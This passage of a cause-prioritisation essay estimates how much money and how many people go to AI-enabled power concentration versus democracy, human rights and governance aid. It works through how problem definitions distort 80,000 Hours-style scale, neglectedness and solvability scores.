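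The spending figure would change as soon as Longview made the awards, and the headcount somewhat later. Longview planned to assess proposals on a rolling basis, and it favours projects that produce something useful within months, so many new hires could be at work by early 2027. New organisations take longer because there are few experienced people to hire.

Some of the money would also go to people already counted, so it wouldn't raise the headcount. In other cases the headcount would grow faster than the effort. Longview offers career funding, typically for about three months, to people who want to move into the field, and suggests that professors of law, economics or political science could use it to buy themselves out of teaching. A professor who spends one term on AI and emergency powers would count under the looser rule, but only for that term. Another might keep working on surveillance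 law much as before, with a new opening chapter about advanced AI. Whether such a person has joined the field depends on how much the new question changes their work, which a grant list doesn't show.

Fields of this kind grow quickly. One analyst counted about 400 people in the AI safety field in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, although a more thorough search the second time may explain part of the increase. A field that starts with a few dozen people can grow much faster in percentage terms, because one large donor is enough to fund the growth. It can also shrink just as fast. The typical Longview grant ends within 18 months, so people hired at the start of 2027 could be looking for other work by mid-2028 unless Longview or someone else renews their funding.

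## People and money devoted to authoritarianism, inequality and the politics of AI

Most people would say that a professor of surveillance law works on AI and power, even if she never writes about advanced AI. Foundations spend far more on work like hers than on the narrow problem. Foundations and governments together spend far more still on elections, courts, human rights and a free press, mostly without considering AI. Anyone estimating the effort devoted to the broad problem has to decide how much of this work to include, and some of those choices make the total several times larger.

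### AI and power under other names

Humanity AI, launched in 2025, is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*, the coalition plans to spend $500 million over five years so that people have a stake in how AI develops. That averages $100 million a year, at least ten times what the narrow problem probably received each year before Longview Philanthropy's grants.

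John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, justified the programme by saying that the stakes are "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies and leaders ...". Anyone worried about the narrow problem would recognise that reason. But the grants don't have to concern those companies or their leaders. Each foundation has committed to one or more of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The education money is for teaching and learning with AI, and the examples given under security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. If the foundations split the money evenly among the five areas, democracy would get $20 million a year. The labour money might also count, since it is meant to stop AI from replacing workers, and people who fear the "intelligence curse" think that ordinary people's political influence depends on their work.

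Even the culture money is a borderline case, because part of its purpose is to protect artists' work and strengthen their ownership of it. The Future of Life Institute's largest grant, to OpenMined, helps owners of news and research charge AI systems for using their material, and the institute funded it under the heading of power concentration. Similar projects could therefore be counted under either power or the arts, depending on who funded them.

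The grants announced in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* are part of Humanity AI, so adding them to its $500 million would probably count them twice. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which wasn't one of the ten founders, announced $73.5 million in grants for 2024 to 144 organisations in support of "human-centered" AI, a label that can cover projects unrelated to power. The total is about $175 million a year if all of McGovern's grants and all of Humanity AI are counted, and $20 million if only an equal fifth of Humanity AI is.

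Research on concentrated power in AI can be closely related to the narrow problem and still fall outside it. For example, one group of researchers has proposed an index that would track how AI shifts power among technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. They use the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. The index would measure each group's power over each of the other three by recording what resources A has, how A can use them, which of B's actions A can affect and by how much, and what each side loses from the pressure. That makes six measures for each of twelve relations, or 72 entries. The researchers' first impression is that technology companies are gaining power over the other groups as hardware gets cheaper, private investment grows and capable models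 become widely available.

By any ordinary standard this is research on how AI concentrates power. But the researchers' examples include companies attracting talent from universities or encouraging governments to pass favourable laws, and the index could be very lopsided in a country whose courts and elections still worked. The research isn't designed to test whether a few people could end up making all the important decisions. A count limited to extreme scenarios would therefore exclude these researchers, and even more clearly those who study bias in particular uses of AI, such as hiring, facial recognition and predictive policing.

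80,000 Hours mentions researchers who study how advanced surveillance could affect political freedom, and others who study the dangers of autonomous weapons. They and researchers who study market power in AI are spread across law schools, computer science departments, rights groups and regulators. Many do this work on ordinary salaries, so it would not appear in a list of grants, and counting everyone at their institutions would include colleagues who work on something else.

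Specialised institutes are easier to identify. 80,000 Hours suggests that people worried about stable totalitarianism could work at institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Institute for Law & AI, RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center or the Simon Institute. Most of their staff are probably already among the roughly 500 non-technical people in the 2025 count of the AI safety field, so adding the institutes to that count would mostly count the same people twice. Many of those 500 work on other risks from AI.

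### Foundation money for democracy and human rights

American foundations give more than ten times as much to democracy in general as Humanity AI and McGovern give to AI and society. *Field in Focus* (2024), a survey by Democracy Fund, a foundation that itself supports democracy, estimates that institutional donors gave between $2.7 billion and $3.4 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, up from about $2 billion a year in 2017 and 2018. The estimate assumes that funders outside the survey increased their giving about as fast as those in it.

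Democracy Fund still considers this a small amount. Even the higher figure was only 0.7% of all American philanthropy in 2022. People in a field with $3 billion a year can sincerely call it neglected because they compare it with other causes that foundations support. Someone who compares it with the narrow problem, which a few dozen people work on, will call it crowded.

The total also depends on which donors and activities are included. According to Fortune's *We will not be intimidated into silence* (2026), charitable foundations can't directly support candidates or parties, but they can pay for voter registration, civic education and journalism. This work may well help prevent a dictatorship, even though few civics teachers, for example, would describe that as their aim.

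The Johnson Center, which studies philanthropy, quotes a total of $9.7 billion for 2022, about three times Democracy Fund's estimate for much the same period. The larger total includes donor-advised funds (accounts from which people give to charities over time), fiscal sponsors (charities that receive money for projects without legal status of their own) and other grantmakers. Some of the difference may be money counted twice because it passed through two of these organisations.

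Large pledges are hard to convert into annual totals. In May 2026 the Open Society Foundations pledged $300 million for democratic rights in the United States. Their chair, Alex Soros, said the money would address both guaranteed rights and broad economic prosperity, so some of it will probably go to economic work. The foundations' previous American democracy strategy spent at least $220 million and included five-year grants. Counting either sum as a single year's spending would overstate the annual effort, as it would with the Future of Life Institute's $4 million.

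Some donors also fund work that other donors regard as harmful. NCRP's *Year-over-year investments in and against democracy* (2025) compares Democracy Fund's figure of $3.2 billion for 2021 with $813 million that went to groups NCRP classes as anti-democracy, up from $336 million in 2017. NCRP is an advocacy group that wants foundations to give differently, and the groups on its list would presumably reject the label. In 80,000 Hours' framework, neglectedness depends on how much effort goes into solving a problem, which gives no reason to subtract the $813 million from the $3.2 billion even if NCRP's classification is right. Opponents make each dollar of that effort achieve less, which already lowers solvability, so subtracting their money would count their effect twice. It would also make the problem look more neglected whenever opponents' funding grew.

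Human rights funding is larger and more international. According to Candid's *Human rights funding tradeoffs, gaps, lessons learned since 2020*, 761 funders in 51 countries gave a record $4.9 billion in 2020, through more than 28,000 grants. That year may not have been typical, because giving rose 21% from 2019 as funders responded to the pandemic and to calls for racial justice. The total also overlaps with the democracy figures, because a foundation could report a grant for a voting rights lawsuit under either heading. The combined total could be anywhere from $4.9 billion, if every democracy grant was also a human rights grant, to between $7.6 billion and $8.3 billion, if none was.

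Funding for these fields seems to be moving in different directions. Democracy Fund reports that most American democracy funders expect to give at least as much in 2026 as in 2025. But the Human Rights Funders Network's *Funding at a Crossroads* describes money for human rights movements worldwide as shrinking rapidly, partly because foundations are uncertain about their own future and partly because governments have cut aid.

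### Official aid

Governments used to be the largest funders of democracy abroad. *The Power of Freedom Philanthropy*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, puts American democracy assistance at roughly $3 billion a year before 2025 and describes it as a significant majority of all funding in the field. If so, total funding was less than $6 billion a year.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, forecasts in *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) that aid for "government and civil society" will fall by 39.8%, or $8.9 billion, between 2024 and 2026. This implies about $22.4 billion of aid in 2024 and about $13.5 billion in 2026. The 2024 figure is almost four times the $6 billion ceiling.

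Much of the gap probably comes from the breadth of the category, which covers human rights, democratic participation and public sector reform. Public sector reform includes, for example, a donor helping a finance ministry collect taxes more efficiently. That efficiency is useful to dictators as well as democracies, and the people who install the ministry's new software probably don't see their work as opposing authoritarianism.

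Ukraine accounts for much of the rest. It received 37.8% of the category in 2024, or about $8.5 billion, which leaves less than $14 billion for every other country. Money that keeps a government running while it fights off an invasion by an authoritarian neighbour arguably counts as work against authoritarianism, but it is odd to group it with grants for election monitors. It could disappear from the total when the war ends, even if the number of election monitors stays the same.

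At the other extreme, donor governments spend very little on human rights defenders, the people whom authoritarian governments most often threaten. According to OMCT's *Funding for Human Rights Defenders Stagnates Despite Rising Global Threats* (2025), they gave defenders $612 million from 2021 to 2023, which is about $204 million a year, or 0.10% of all official aid. Spending on people who directly resist abuses of power may therefore make up about a hundredth of the large category it belongs to.

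### The cuts since 2025

A 2024 count would now be badly out of date. Carothers (2026), in *America Walks Away from Global Democracy*, reports that the Trump administration eliminated close to 90% of American democracy aid in under six months. He argues that this was deliberate and went beyond the general foreign aid cuts, because officials saw democracy programmes as a cover for "woke" values and as hostile to friendly right-leaning governments.

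Other accounts fit this estimate. The ONE Campaign's *US aid cuts are damaging democracy* reports that the government terminated 97% of the democracy, human rights and governance programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency, and more than half of the State Department's related programmes. The National Endowment for Democracy, a private organisation that Congress funds, survived, and Carothers puts its share of earlier American democracy aid at around 10%. If little else survived, the total cut would be about 90%.

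The ONE Campaign also says that the cuts came to more than $14 billion. The United States had been spending roughly $3 billion a year, so this figure must cover several years of grants, a wider range of programmes, or both. It therefore cannot be subtracted from an annual total.

The budget that Congress passed for 2026 suggests a much smaller decline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026), Congress directed the government to make $2.175 billion available for democracy assistance for fiscal year 2026, 25% less than the $2.9 billion for 2025. It gave the National Endowment for Democracy another $315 million, the same as before.

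The 25% refers to the money Congress told the government to make available, and the 90% refers to the programmes the administration ended. These figures can differ because the government doesn't always spend what Congress directs. In July 2025 Congress agreed to take back a substantial part of that year's money from the accounts that fund democracy assistance and other foreign aid, and in August the administration cancelled more without Congress acting. Youngs and Carothers wrote in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (June 2026) that the State Department was only starting to clarify how it would spend its remaining money. American government effort in 2026 could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to about three quarters of its old level.

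The money spent may also go to different work. Congress wants the 2026 programmes to focus on adversarial countries, countries that threaten national security, and countries trying to strengthen their democratic institutions. The Congressional Research Service also cites media reports that the administration is exploring ways to fund ideologically aligned think tanks in Western Europe. People would disagree about whether that is support for democracy, but a total based on the names of budget lines would include it either way.

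Europe hasn't made up for the American cuts. Youngs and Carothers find that the EU and Sweden offered emergency money to some groups that lost American grants, but that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have all cut democracy aid since early 2025. Britain has reduced its total aid budget to the lowest level in fifty years and cut democracy work disproportionately. The EU's proposed next budget raises external aid overall but drops the part reserved for democracy and human rights, on the argument that other programmes will absorb the work. If the proposal passes, it will be hard to tell whether spending on democracy has fallen or has moved into those programmes.

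The OECD's projection may understate the decline in work against authoritarianism. The OECD estimates spending by sector by dividing each country's projected total in the same proportions as in 2024. This assumes that the United States cut governance about as deeply as most other sectors, whereas Carothers says the administration singled democracy out. But the projection may overstate the decline for Ukraine, because it covers only aid from individual countries and some support has moved to EU institutions. OECD (2026) figures for 2025 show aid to Ukraine of all kinds falling by 38.2% counting only what countries gave directly, but rising by 18.7%, to $44.9 billion, including the EU. Final data for 2025 are due in December 2026.

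American foundations could hardly replace what the government stopped spending. To cover 90 per cent of $3 billion, or $2.7 billion, they would have to roughly double their democracy giving and send all of the increase abroad. Youngs and Carothers report that few new foundations have entered the field. Organisations such as the National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute still exist but are much smaller. A list of organisations would therefore make the field look almost as crowded as it was in 2024, even though it has less money and fewer staff.

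### Why 80,000 Hours' estimate is so much lower

In its 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spends between $10 million and $100 million a year on "somewhat-related" problems. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) puts the annual grants of the National Endowment for Democracy alone at $286 million, almost three times the top of that range.

80,000 Hours describes the estimate differently in two places. The opening summary mentions researchers, think tanks and international organisations that protect human rights or resist democratic backsliding, and presents the range as spending on problems like these. The estimate is far too low for that description. Later in the profile, the same range covers only think tanks and research institutes that work to protect democratic institutions. The examples are the Center for Strategic and International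 Studies, Freedom House, V-Dem, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and university centres at Stanford and Notre Dame. Many of these institutions also work on many other subjects, so $100 million is a believable upper limit for the part of their budgets that concerns democracy.

Most of the gap between this range and the larger totals comes from organisations that do practical work rather than research, such as observing elections, running independent newspapers, defending activists in court and training members of parliament. Adding American democracy aid at its pre-2025 level ($3 billion) and American democracy philanthropy (about $3 billion) raises the total from $100 million to around $6 billion. Widening official aid to the OECD's whole category for government and civil society raises it to about $25 billion.

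An even broader count would include military spending. 80,000 Hours points out that a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country, and suggests that a large fraction of NATO's military spending might therefore count. It put that spending at almost $1.2 trillion for 2023, and ThePrint gives $1.4 trillion for 2025. Even 1% of the 2025 figure would be $14 billion, more than the OECD's projection for all governance aid in 2026. 80,000 Hours also mentions the 13,000 members of the American Foreign Service, since part of their work supports democratic institutions abroad. It accepts that if even a small fraction of this money buys effective prevention, one more person working on the problem would seem to matter a lot less.

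80,000 Hours replies that almost none of these institutions are thinking about how the worst outcomes could come about, such as through a breakthrough in AI that makes large-scale conquest possible again. That may be right, but it is a judgment about how relevant the spending is, and it applies to election monitors as much as to armies. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who worked entirely on stable totalitarianism, so its own estimates already range from zero to some part of $1.2 trillion.

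### Government budgets are not spending on prevention

NATO countries buy weapons for many reasons, including deterring their neighbours and supporting jobs in the defence industry, so it would be hard to work out what fraction of the money is meant to prevent permanent dictatorship. A rough test is whether the spending would stop if the danger disappeared. If nobody were trying to undermine a democracy, most of the work the National Endowment for Democracy funds would lose its purpose, but finance ministries would still want better software and most countries would still want an army.

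Military spending is also a poor measure of effort against power concentration, because an army can be used to take power, the danger that *AI-enabled coups* covers. Governments that spend more on autonomous weapons without adding safeguards are probably making such a coup easier. Counting that spending as effort against the problem would make it look less neglected just as it got worse.

A government can fund democracy projects without being committed to democracy. Youngs and Carothers note that South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol made supporting democracy a foreign policy priority and allocated $100 million to democracy projects across the Indo-Pacific from late 2024. At the end of that year he imposed martial law at home, and he lost office as a result. His projects might have been good, but they did not employ the people who protected South Korean democracy that winter, and no count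 of spending on democracy would have included those people.

Competition authorities are more directly relevant, because some of their staff investigate the companies that build AI. But most of their work concerns other industries. Officials who examine a supermarket merger, for example, are trying to prevent higher prices. Counting every authority's whole budget would therefore include many people who don't work on AI. Counting only the officials who handle AI cases would be more accurate, though many of them would be as hard to classify as the competition lawyer who studies cloud computing.

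Inequality is part of the broad problem by definition, and governments fight it mainly through taxes, pensions, schools and benefits. Including those would make every other figure here negligible. A more modest choice would be to include all official aid to poorer countries, which the OECD puts at $174.3 billion for 2025. Carothers offers some support for this when he argues that education, better health and less economic marginalisation often help democratic politics. But vaccinating children reduces disease, and it would be strange to call the problem of authoritarian rule well funded because aid pays for vaccinations. Research on extreme wealth by economists, or on how dictators keep power by political scientists, fits much better. Universities pay for most of this research out of general budgets, so its cost is rarely reported separately.

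### The nested counts

Adding these totals together can count the same dollar several times. Congress funds the National Endowment for Democracy, which gives grants to a group that monitors elections. Adding the appropriation, the grants and the group's budget would count most of this money three times. A similar problem arises when a foundation funds a think tank's research on autocracy, or when a Ford grant on AI and elections counts towards both Humanity AI and Ford's democracy programme. The safest rule is to count money only where it enters the field.

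The table applies this rule where the figures allow. Each row includes the rows above it. Where two totals might overlap, the table gives a range, from the combined total if they overlap completely to the combined total if they don't overlap at all.

| What the count includes | Money a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled power concentration only | Up to $10 million | A few dozen |
| Plus foundation programmes on AI and society | $20 million–$180 million | 100–900 |
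| Plus think tanks and research institutes on democracy | $30 million–$280 million | 150–1,400 |
| Plus foundation giving to democracy and human rights | $4.9 billion–$8.6 billion | 25,000–43,000 |
| Plus American democracy aid | $5.2 billion–$11.1 billion | 26,000–56,000 |
| Plus all other official aid for government and civil society | $18 billion–$22 billion | 92,000–110,000 |

The number of people in each row below the first is the money divided by $200,000, the cost of a full-time researcher used earlier for the narrow problem. The true numbers could be smaller, because some of the money buys ballot boxes and office space. But the numbers in the last three rows may well be too low, because a human rights lawyer in a poor country may cost a tenth as much as a researcher in Oxford, and volunteers cost nothing.

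For AI and society, the low figure includes a fifth of Humanity AI's money, assuming an equal five-way split, and the high figure includes all of it plus McGovern's grants. For American aid, the low figure assumes that the government spends only the National Endowment for Democracy's $315 million, and the high figure assumes that it also spends everything Congress directed for 2026. Before the cuts, the last two rows would have been about $8 billion to $12 billion and $27 billion to $31 billion. The figures for foundation giving to democracy and human rights date from 2020 to 2022. Using the Johnson Center's $9.7 billion instead of Democracy Fund's estimate would raise the top of the last three ranges by about $6 billion.

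The table leaves out armies, diplomats, tax and welfare systems, and development aid for other purposes, because none of these exists mainly to stop anyone from taking too much power. It also leaves out competition authorities, academic research on inequality and authoritarian rule, and work on surveillance and autonomous weapons that these foundations don't fund. But some people in these last three areas are trying to limit concentrated power, so the true totals for the broad problem are probably higher than those in the table.

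## How a change of definition changes the score

To show how the choice between these totals affects the score, this example uses $10 million a year for the narrow problem and $10 billion a year, including that $10 million, for the broad one. All figures in the example are illustrative.

80,000 Hours' scoring table gives these budgets neglectedness scores of 8 and 2, so the narrow problem is 1,000 times more neglected. (80,000 Hours' text at one point scores $10 billion as 4, apparently by mistake.) But an extra dollar spent on the narrow problem isn't worth 1,000 times as much, because that problem is also smaller.

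### Matching scale to effort

Suppose solving the broad problem would do 100 units of good, and the narrow problem accounts for 5 of those units. Suppose also that the two are equally solvable, so that doubling the effort on either would solve 10% of it.

An extra $1 million raises spending on the narrow problem by 10%, which solves about 1% of it and does 0.05 units of good. The same $1 million raises spending on the broad problem by 0.01%, which solves 0.001% of it and does 0.001 units of good. The money does 50 times as much good on the narrow problem.

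Now suppose someone describes the stakes of the broad problem, including all the harm that dictators and inequality do, but counts only the people who work on AI-enabled power concentration. The extra $1 million then seems to solve 1% of a problem worth 100 units, which would be one unit of good, or 1,000 times as much as it would do on the broad problem. This estimate is 20 times too high. 80,000 Hours tells readers to assess scale and neglectedness "as a pair" to prevent this error.

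The opposite mismatch, which pairs the narrow problem's 5 units of scale with the broad problem's budget, is an even bigger mistake. A sceptic might make it by agreeing that only AI-driven seizures of power are at issue, then objecting that governments and foundations already spend $10 billion a year on democracy. This makes the narrow problem look 1,000 times less promising than it is, unless all of that money helps with the narrow problem as much as money aimed at it.

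The table shows all four pairings in points. The broad problem has a scale score of 14, which on 80,000 Hours' rubric means solving it would be as good as reducing the risk of extinction by 1%. The narrow problem has a twentieth of that scale, so its score is 2.6 points lower.

| Pairing | Scale | Solvability | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scale, broad effort | 14 | 6 | 2 | 22 |
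| Narrow scale, narrow effort | 11.4 | 6 | 8 | 25.4 |
| Broad scale, narrow effort | 14 | 6 | 8 | 28 |
| Narrow scale, broad effort | 11.4 | 6 | 2 | 19.4 |

The narrow problem's true lead is 3.4 points, just short of the four that 80,000 Hours wants before it is reasonably confident. The first mismatch raises the lead to six points, which is enough for reasonable confidence. The second mismatch puts the narrow problem 2.6 points behind.

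A score can combine the scale of the broad problem with the effort spent on the narrow one and still be right, if it also lowers solvability. Doubling the $10 million would solve 10% of the narrow problem but only 0.5% of the broad one. Using 0.5% instead of 10% makes the result 20 times smaller, which exactly cancels the error of applying the narrow problem's percentage to the broad problem.

### When the narrow problem wins

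Dividing the marginal value of work on the narrow problem by the marginal value of work on the broad one gives a general rule:

narrow ÷ broad = (share of scale ÷ share of effort) × relative solvability

The shares are the fractions of the broad problem's scale and effort that belong to the narrow problem, and relative solvability is the narrow problem's solvability divided by the broad problem's. If the two are equally solvable, the narrow problem scores higher whenever its share of the scale exceeds its share of the effort. Here its share of the effort is 0.1%, so its score is 50 times as high as the broad problem's if it has 5% of the scale, ten times as high if it has 1%, and equal if it has 0.1%.

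So anyone who accepts these budgets and assumes the two problems are equally solvable can prefer the broad one only if they think AI-enabled power concentration makes up less than a thousandth of its scale. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by what matters for future generations, which favours a danger that could last for centuries. Someone who cares mostly about people living under authoritarian governments today, and doubts that AI will ever let a dozen people rule the world, could put the share much lower, perhaps below a thousandth.

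The two scores are consistent because the broad problem's score is an average over its parts. Suppose a donor splits $1 million in the same proportions as existing spending. The narrow problem gets $1,000, which does 0.00005 units of good, and everything else gets $999,000, which does 0.00095 units. The total is 0.001 units, as the broad score implies. But a donor who can choose where the money goes has no reason to split it that way.

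Equal solvability is a substantial assumption, though there are reasons to think solvability rarely varies as much as neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes as its baseline a problem where doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. If a problem were ten times less solvable, solving 10% would take about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the effort. If it were ten times more solvable, one doubling would solve all of it. Most problems should fall between these two. To cancel a 50-fold advantage, the broad problem would have to be near the top of this range and the narrow one near the bottom.

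Cotton-Barratt's formula for solvability leads to a similar conclusion. It takes the chance of success by the time total spending reaches some multiple of today's total, and divides it by the natural logarithm of that multiple. A 50% chance by the time spending has grown 1,000-fold gives 0.07, and a two-thirds chance by the time it has grown 100-fold gives 0.14. These expectations are very different, but the solvability estimates differ only by a factor of two. The exception is a problem that may be impossible to solve at any price. If nothing done now could affect who controls advanced AI in thirty years, the narrow problem's solvability is close to zero and its low headcount is irrelevant.

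Both arguments depend on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and so does the idea that a field of fifty people and a field of fifty thousand could be equally solvable. Cotton-Barratt justifies the assumption by imagining a field of separate questions, some thousands of times harder than others, where the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If the difficulties are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, about as many questions cost between $1 million and $10 million to answer as cost between $10 million and $100 million. Answering the second group does about as much good as answering the first, but costs ten times as much.

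There is some evidence for this pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of drugs approved in the United States has risen at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially, though he isn't sure that this is entirely because the easy discoveries came first. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew logarithmically with the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in new ones.

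The narrow problem is new enough that the square-root curve could apply to it. If both problems followed that curve, a doubling from $10 billion would solve about 32 times as large a share as a doubling from $10 million, and the 50-fold advantage would shrink to 1.6. The advantage therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Applying the square root to both problems is an extreme case, since work on democracy and human rights is not a new field, and counting first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress.

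The result also depends on whether effort means annual spending or total spending to date. Suppose spending has grown by 50% a year on the narrow problem and 3% a year on the broad one. The totals to date would then be about $30 million and $340 billion, a ratio of more than 11,000 instead of 1,000. Cotton-Barratt's formula uses the total to date when a problem's only funder is deciding whether to spend now or later. When other people will keep funding the work whatever a newcomer does, one of his approximations uses annual spending, because an extra dollar brings the solution forward by a fraction of a year's work. People who join a field are usually in this second situation, so annual spending seems the better measure here.

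### Dividing a problem into parts

A smaller problem isn't automatically a better one to work on. If we divide the broad problem into ten parts with equal scale and funding, each part has 10 units of scale and $1 billion a year. Each part's neglectedness score rises from 2 to 4 because it gets a tenth of the money, and its scale score falls by two points. An extra $1 million still does 0.001 units of good, but anyone who looked only at neglectedness would think each part was ten times more promising than the whole.

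St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, gives an extreme example of this by defining a cause area as donating one particular dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation. Presumably nobody else is working on that, so it is about as neglected as a cause can be. It is also tiny, and calling it a cause area doesn't change how many mosquito nets the dollar buys.

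Dividing the problem matters when the money is spread unevenly, because the average then hides real differences between the parts. If all ten parts were equally solvable, but nine shared the $10 billion equally and the tenth received $10 million, an extra dollar would do about 110 times as much good in the tenth part as in any of the others.

The formula doesn't give a score for a part that nobody works on. Neglectedness is undefined because an extra dollar isn't a definite percentage of zero. Solvability is zero because doubling zero effort adds no effort and so solves nothing. Calculating the score would mean multiplying an undefined number by zero, so we can't use the formula to judge whether the first person to work on the problem would achieve a great deal or nothing.

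This can happen with real definitions. For example, a strict count of the people who work directly on stable totalitarianism gives zero. To deal with this, 80,000 Hours assumes a minimum of $1 million a year, because even obscure problems usually attract somebody's attention and some problems will receive more effort in future.

A floor of $1 million gives a usable answer, but if the true figure is $100,000, the floor makes the problem look ten times less neglected than it is. The floor can also mislead when applied to the parts of a problem whose total budget is known. Splitting the $10 million narrow problem into 100 equal parts gives each part $100,000. Raising each part to $1 million brings the total to $100 million, ten times the actual spending. Every part then looks ten times less promising than the whole, though dividing the problem should have made no difference. The floor should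 therefore apply only to problems whose funding is unknown.

It may be better in such cases to set the formula aside and ask what the first $1 million would pay for. The discussion of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* includes two examples in which it might pay for very little. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million would barely have improved the chance of vaccinating the world, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have improved it a lot. Another commenter looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat, found no organisation working on it, and concluded that there was nowhere to send the money. (Early money can still be worthwhile if it persuades others to follow or pays someone to start the missing organisation.)

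### Counting indirect effort

In the example so far, each dollar counts fully towards the narrow problem or not at all. But someone who defends independent courts may also be making an AI-enabled seizure of power less likely. Similarly, 80,000 Hours thinks most progress on preventing ageing has probably come from biomedical researchers working on related questions.

We can describe this kind of help with a transfer weight, w, which is the fraction of a dollar of indirect effort that counts as a dollar of direct effort. If w is 1%, then $100 spent on courts and elections does as much against AI-enabled power concentration as $1 aimed at it. Total effective effort is the direct effort plus w times the indirect effort. With logarithmic returns, progress grows with the logarithm of this total. The slope of a logarithm is one divided by the quantity inside it, so:

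marginal value of a direct dollar ∝ 1 ÷ (direct effort + w × indirect effort)

In the example, direct effort is $10 million and indirect effort is the rest of the broad problem's budget, about $10 billion. The table shows results for several values of the weight w. The last column compares the progress from doubling direct effort with the progress the same doubling would bring if w were zero.

| w | Effective effort | Marginal value falls by a factor of | Value relative to the broad problem | Progress from doubling direct effort |
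|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | 50 times | 100% |
| 0.1% | $20 million | 2 | 25 times | 58% |
| 1% | $110 million | 11 | 4.5 times | 13% |
| 10% | $1.01 billion | 101 | 0.5 times | 1.4% |

Even a small weight makes a large difference, because there is 1,000 times as much indirect effort as direct effort. At w = 0.1%, indirect effort contributes as much as direct effort on the narrow problem. At w = 10%, an extra dollar does half as much good on the narrow problem as on the broad one.

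The narrow problem stops scoring higher than the broad one at a weight of about 4.9%, which is the narrow problem's share of the scale (5%) minus its share of the direct effort (0.1%). This follows from the earlier rule, with effective effort in place of direct effort. The narrow problem scores higher when its share of the scale exceeds its share of the effort, including the effort that helps by accident. If it made up half of the broad problem's scale, the weight would have to be about 50% for the two scores to be equal.

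People who disagree about whether the problem is neglected often disagree about w without saying so. Counting only the few dozen specialists sets w at zero, while counting every dollar spent on democracy sets it at 100%. The higher value assumes that an election monitor in Malawi does as much to prevent an AI-enabled coup as an engineer who checks models for hidden loyalties. Few people would defend either value if asked directly.

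Using a single weight for all indirect effort is a simplification. Suppose $100 million of the $10 billion goes to work on AI and society with a weight of 10%, and the other $9.9 billion has a weight of 0.1%. Each part then adds about $10 million of effective effort. An estimate of w should therefore start with the most closely related work, even if it is a small part of the budget.

The formula can't handle work that makes the problem worse, such as building autonomous weapons that would obey a head of state who broke the law. If this work had a weight of −0.1%, $10 billion of indirect effort would exactly cancel the $10 million of direct effort, and the value of another dollar would become infinite. Harmful work is better treated as raising the scale of the problem, by making the disaster more likely, or as lowering solvability, by making each remedy less effective.

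Nobody knows w precisely, so we should average the value of a direct dollar over the possible weights. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally likely, the expected value falls by a factor of five, and most of what remains comes from the possibility that w is only 0.1%. Averaging the weights first gives 3.7%, and putting that into the formula overstates the fall as a factor of 38. St Jules warns of a related mistake, which is to average logarithmic scores instead of the quantities they represent. Here that would give a factor of 13.

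### Lowering solvability instead

80,000 Hours usually allows for indirect effort in the solvability score. This gives much the same answer if assessors actually make the adjustment, though it can look like undercounting.

If w = 1%, effective effort is $110 million, of which $10 million is direct. Doubling the direct effort raises the total by 9%, to $120 million. On a logarithmic curve, this achieves ln(120/110) ÷ ln 2, or about an eighth, of what doubling the total would. People doing related work have already tried many of the promising ideas, so new recruits find less to do. If doubling direct effort would solve 10% of the problem with no indirect help, it solves about 1.25% here.

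Lowering solvability in this way divides the value of an extra dollar by eight, but the formula with w divides it by 11. The results differ because solvability measures the effect of doubling spending, while marginal value measures the effect of one more dollar. On a logarithmic curve with no indirect effort, the first dollars of a doubling have more effect than the last. When indirect effort dominates, the doubling barely increases total effort, so the first and last dollars have almost the same effect. If we measured solvability by the effect of a 1% increase instead, both methods would give a factor of 11. The results never differ by more than a factor of 1.44, which is small compared with the uncertainty about w.

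Mixing the two methods gives the wrong score. Counting only direct effort but leaving solvability at 10% makes the narrow problem look 11 times better than it is. Adding the weighted indirect effort to the total and also cutting solvability to an eighth of its value counts the same help twice, which makes the problem look eight times worse than it is.

The first mistake seems more likely. Dividing solvability by eight lowers the score by 1.8 points, and 80,000 Hours says solvability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score. An assessor who gives the narrow problem a 4 may have already accounted for everyone who defends courts and elections or may have forgotten them, and the score would be the same either way. Stating w separately at least lets a critic see which number to dispute.

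### Harmless and misleading changes

Some changes of definition alter every factor without changing the value of an extra dollar. Fewer than 10% of the world's people are undernourished, so we could say that humanity has solved more than 90% of undernourishment, but people usually define the problem as the hunger that remains. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that this choice doesn't matter, because the smaller problem has less scale but each meal solves a larger share of it. Likewise, it doesn't matter whether the narrow problem includes the coups that constitutions already prevent, as long as we adjust scale and solvability together.

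Widening the goal is misleading if the work stays the same. An organisation that checks AI models for secret loyalties could say that it works on "good government for all future generations". This might raise the scale of its problem a thousandfold, but its engineers would still run the same checks, so the problem's solvability score would have to fall a thousandfold. If the organisation kept the old solvability score, or assumed a typical one, it would look 1,000 times more effective because it had changed its mission statement.

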